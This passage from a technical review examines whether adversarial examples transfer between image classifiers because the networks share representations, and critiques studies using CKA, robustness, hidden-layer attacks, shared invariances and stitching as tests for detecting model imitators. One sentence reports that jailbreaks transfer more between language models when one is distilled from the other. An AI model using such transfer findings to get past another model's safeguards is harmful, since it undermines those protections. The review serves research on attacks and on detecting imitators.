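To find out which design choices affected similarity, they described each network by 13 components and trained a regression model to predict how similar two networks were from the components that differed between them. The broad type of network (convolutional, transformer or MLP-Mixer) had the most influence. The design of the input layer mattered about as much as basic components such as the activation function.

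When Hwang and colleagues sorted the networks into ten groups by similarity, the input layer sometimes mattered more than whether a network was convolutional or a transformer. ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network, landed in a group made up mostly of transformers. Like many of them, it begins by cutting the image into patches of 4 × 4 pixels. A vision transformer that uses 32 × 32 pixel patches landed in a different group from one that uses 16 × 16.

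These results link transfer to how a network is built, which probably affects the features it learns. But Hwang and colleagues did not measure any hidden layers. They justify their score as an approximation to similarity in gradients and decision boundaries, which are both properties of the input-output map. They also checked the score against the networks' behavior. Across 2,346 pairs, combining two networks reduced errors more when the networks were less similar, with a modest correlation of −0.32 that accounts for about a tenth of the variation.

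They also tested whether the score predicts how well distillation works by training 25 small vision transformers, each on the answers of a different original. Overall, imitators of more similar originals tended to be slightly less accurate (correlation −0.32, p = 0.12). Greater similarity went with higher accuracy when the original was itself a transformer (correlation 0.70), but with lower accuracy for the other originals (−0.51).

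The reported p-values (0.078 and 0.030) are consistent with a split of seven transformers and 18 other networks, so the positive correlation could easily be chance. Hwang and colleagues suggest that imitators can easily follow a similar original, while a very different one mainly prevents overfitting. The experiment also doesn't establish whether imitators copy similar originals more closely, because accuracy doesn't measure how faithfully an imitator copies its original.

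### Predicting transfer from CKA

Klause and Bunzel (2025), in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, measured internal similarity directly by computing CKA between the layers of 20 convolutional networks. They averaged the CKA values for each pair of networks and compared the averages with transfer rates for 14 attacks. The averages ranged only from 0.32 to 0.57, partly because they included comparisons between early layers of one network and late layers of another. A second score, restricted to layers at similar depths, ranged from 0.40 to 0.75 but gave no better results.

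No attack's transfer rate correlated consistently with similarity across the networks. AlexNet and the VGG and DenseNet families showed signs of a relationship, but the ResNet and RegNet families showed none. Some individual correlations exceeded 0.8, but Klause and Bunzel saw no pattern in them. For two of the attacks with high correlations for AlexNet, the transfer rates used to compute the correlation differed by only 7 percentage points.

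The paper's most positive result is a decision tree that predicted transfer rates from the similarity scores and the number of layers in each network. For black-box attacks, it came within one percentage point of the true rate in 74% of untargeted cases and 96% of targeted ones, and it did nearly as well for Carlini and Wagner's attack. But for all attacks together, its errors were larger than those from always predicting the average.

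Even the successful predictions may depend little on similarity. Few of the 20 networks are likely to have the same number of layers, so the tree could have used the layer counts to identify each network and learned how easily that network is fooled. SqueezeNet is also a counterexample to a simple link between similarity and transfer, because the transfer rate between it and its most similar partner, MNASNet, was among the lowest.

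The transfer rates are also puzzling. Most attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time on other networks, but only about 87% of the time on the networks they were crafted on. Targeted attacks transferred 75% to 94% of the time, whereas Liu and colleagues found at most 4% for examples crafted on a single ImageNet network. The study may have counted successes in an unusual way, so it offers little evidence for or against a link.

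Experiments that change representational similarity are more informative than those that only observe it. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2026) found that distilling one language model from another increased both the similarity of their representations and their shared vulnerability. However, distillation also changes a model's outputs, so representational similarity may not cause the extra transfer.

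### Slightly robust networks

An attack can also probe the second network's representation. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, chose two photographs, x and y, and altered y until a ResNet-50 represented it almost as it represented x. They then ran x and the altered y through a different network and measured the cosine similarity of the two resulting representations. If the networks rely on the same features, the second network should also represent the altered y much as it represents x. Both of the compared representations come from the second network, so rotations between networks can't affect the result.

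They repeated this with ten target photographs and 990 starting photographs, using an ordinary ResNet-50 and several more robust versions, each trained on larger adversarial changes than the last. In separate tests, they crafted ordinary targeted examples and counted how often the second network gave the chosen label. In both sets of tests, they changed each pixel by at most 16/255. In the table, "slightly robust" and "very robust" refer to networks trained with changes of total length 0.1 and 5, respectively.

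| Second network | Chosen label, examples from the ordinary network | Chosen label, from the slightly robust network | Cosine, from the ordinary network | Cosine, from the slightly robust network | Cosine, from the very robust network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 0.333 | 0.528 | 0.333 |
| DenseNet121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 0.672 | 0.726 | 0.584 |
| EfficientNetB4 | 39.6% | 68.9% | 0.085 | 0.237 | 0.074 |
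| Vision transformer | 3.9% | 33.4% | 0.066 | 0.195 | 0.086 |
| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 0.529 | 0.585 | 0.566 |

CLIP is a transformer trained to match images with captions instead of sorting them into ImageNet classes. Even so, adversarial examples from a slightly robust convolutional network moved its representation towards the target and sometimes produced the chosen label. Slight robustness raised both measures for every network tested on both, which supports a link between transfer and shared features.

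Springer and colleagues think that slightly robust networks use features that every ordinary network also uses. They suggest that as robustness increases further, a network begins to ignore fragile patterns that ordinary networks still rely on, and its adversarial examples lose their effect on those networks.

The ordinary ResNet-50 is evidence against the link. Its targeted examples made EfficientNetB4 give the chosen label 39.6% of the time, but its examples made to copy a whole representation reached a cosine similarity of only 0.085, barely above the very robust network's 0.074. Springer and colleagues conclude that ordinary networks may share only a few very vulnerable features, which would be enough to change a label without changing most of the representation.

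This conclusion goes slightly beyond the data. The 39.6% and the 0.085 come from different sets of examples, so they don't show that the successful examples left most features undisturbed. An attack designed to match every number in a representation may also use much of its limited change on features that have little effect on the label.

The cosines also lack a baseline, because the paper's table omits the similarity of unaltered photographs. For CLIP, that similarity is probably close to 0.529, since examples from the ordinary network almost never produced the chosen label. A cosine of 0.5 can therefore mean no effect in one network and a strong effect in another, so only comparisons within a row are safe.

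Slight robustness can make an unrelated model look like an imitator. Suppose the original is VGG16 and the suspect is a slightly robust ResNet-50 that never learned from it. With an ordinary ResNet-50 as the reference model, the excess targeted transfer would be almost 39 percentage points, all of it due to robustness. A reference model therefore has to match the suspect in robustness as well as in architecture and data.

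### Transferred attacks inside the second network

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Revisit Similarity of Neural Network Representations From Graph Perspective*, took a more direct approach by following the same adversarial examples through several VGG networks trained from different starting weights. Their measure links each image to the few images that a layer represents most similarly, then compares the links in two networks. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, the networks were fairly similar at every depth. On adversarial examples crafted against one of them, the hidden layers differed much more, although the examples fooled the other networks too. Chen and colleagues concluded that the examples do not transfer by activating the same features.

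The experiment does not establish this. The attacks fooled the network under attack only 41% to 56% of the time, so each batch mixed successes with failures, and the discussion gives no transfer rates. The attacks were also untargeted, so the networks may have given different wrong labels, which could explain the difference in their activity.

Another result in the same paper further weakens the conclusion. Chen and colleagues ran different kinds of attack against a single VGG network and compared its representations of the resulting images. The representations were similar in the early layers and became less similar in the later ones. Because they all came from the same network, dissimilar activity on adversarial images does not by itself indicate different features.

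Gupta and colleagues attacked the hidden layers of their ten ResNet-18 networks, which were trained the same way on CIFAR-10 but with different random seeds. They took 20 images from one class and searched for a single change that, when added to all of them, would make a network answer with one particular wrong class. In some runs they added the change to the pixels, and in others to the representation at layer 1, 5, 7 or 9, which the later layers then processed.

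The changes to hidden layers were as effective as those to the pixels on the networks under attack, but only the pixel changes regularly worked on other networks. Designing a hidden-layer change to work on seven networks at once did not improve transfer, and allowing larger changes only strengthened the attack on the original targets. Layer 1 was a partial exception, perhaps because the networks' representations have not yet diverged much there.

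The networks may still share features but store them in different coordinates. Adding a fixed vector to a layer tests whether the networks' individual neurons correspond, and nothing in training makes them correspond across random seeds.

The pixel attacks' success is not clear evidence of shared fragile features either. The smallest limit on the change was 0.25, well above the 8/255 common in such tests. One large pattern added to every image might contain visible parts of the target class, which any competent classifier would recognise.

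### Tests that would say more

Targeted transfer is the easiest improvement because it requires only the second model's answers. Springer and colleagues argue that when a chosen label transfers, the two networks probably rely on similar information and use it in the same way. With 1,000 classes, a network that erred at random would give the chosen label about 0.1% of the time, so even a rate of 4% is well above chance. Their version that targets a whole representation is stricter, because many features must change together, but it requires access to the second network's hidden layers.

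Transfer tests identify changes that affect both models. Finding changes that affect neither, called shared invariances, is equally informative. Suppose one car classifier encodes only the car's body and the road, while another also encodes the sky. Replacing a blue sky with a grey one would change only the second model's representation. Changing the car's body would affect both, so a test limited to such changes would miss the difference.

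In *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022) measure how far one network shares another's invariances. For each ordinary image, they start from random pixels and adjust them until the first network represents the result almost exactly as it represents the image. They then use CKA to compare a second network's representations of the ordinary and constructed images. A score near 1 means that the second network also represents the two sets similarly.

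The table gives their results for pairs of ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights. Where a cell has two values, each comes from using a different network of the pair to construct the images.

| Pair of networks | Ordinary CKA | Shared invariance | Same label on the constructed images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both ordinary | 0.967 | 0.605 and 0.562 | 52% and 35% |
| Both adversarially trained | 0.937 | 0.934 and 0.939 | 89% and 90% |
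| One of each | 0.536 | 0.405 and 0.509 | 14% and 56% |

The two ordinary networks are of the same kind as those of Gupta and colleagues. They are almost identical by CKA, but inputs that one represents alike are often represented differently by the other. Nanda and colleagues explain that ordinary CKA can't detect this because it only compares representations of a given set of images. To find out what a network is invariant to, one has to change its input and check whether the representation changes. CKA is also symmetric, while shared invariance is not. A network that gives every input the same representation shares all the invariances of any other network, but the other network need not share all of its invariances.

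The constructed images start as noise and may look nothing like photographs, so a low score partly reflects how networks treat inputs they would never receive in use. The scores also depend on how the images are chosen. When Nanda and colleagues searched for inputs that one network treats as unchanged and the other as very different, all the scores fell below 0.1, even for the two adversarially trained networks. For an imitator, the useful figure would again be an excess, measured as how much more closely its invariances match the original's than a reference model's do.

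Klabunde and colleagues describe a third approach, called stitching, which connects the early layers of one network to the late layers of another through a small trained converting layer. Both networks' own weights stay fixed. If the combined network is nearly as accurate as the second network was, the second network's late layers can work with the first network's features. A rotation no longer matters, because the converting layer can undo it.

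Stitching can overstate how similar two networks are if the converting layer learns part of the task itself, so researchers usually keep that layer simple, often a single linear transformation. The position of the join also matters. Chen and colleagues attached late layers with random weights to the early layers of a trained network, and their measure of functional similarity was higher the later they made the join. At a late join, the trained layers had already done most of the computation for the task. A good result from a late join is therefore weak evidence about the network that supplied the late layers.

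Stitching could also fix the test on hidden layers. One could craft a change to the imitator's representation, convert it with a layer fitted on ordinary images, and add the result to the original's representation. If the original then gave the chosen wrong label more often than it did with changes from a reference model, the imitator would share both the feature and the way the original uses it.
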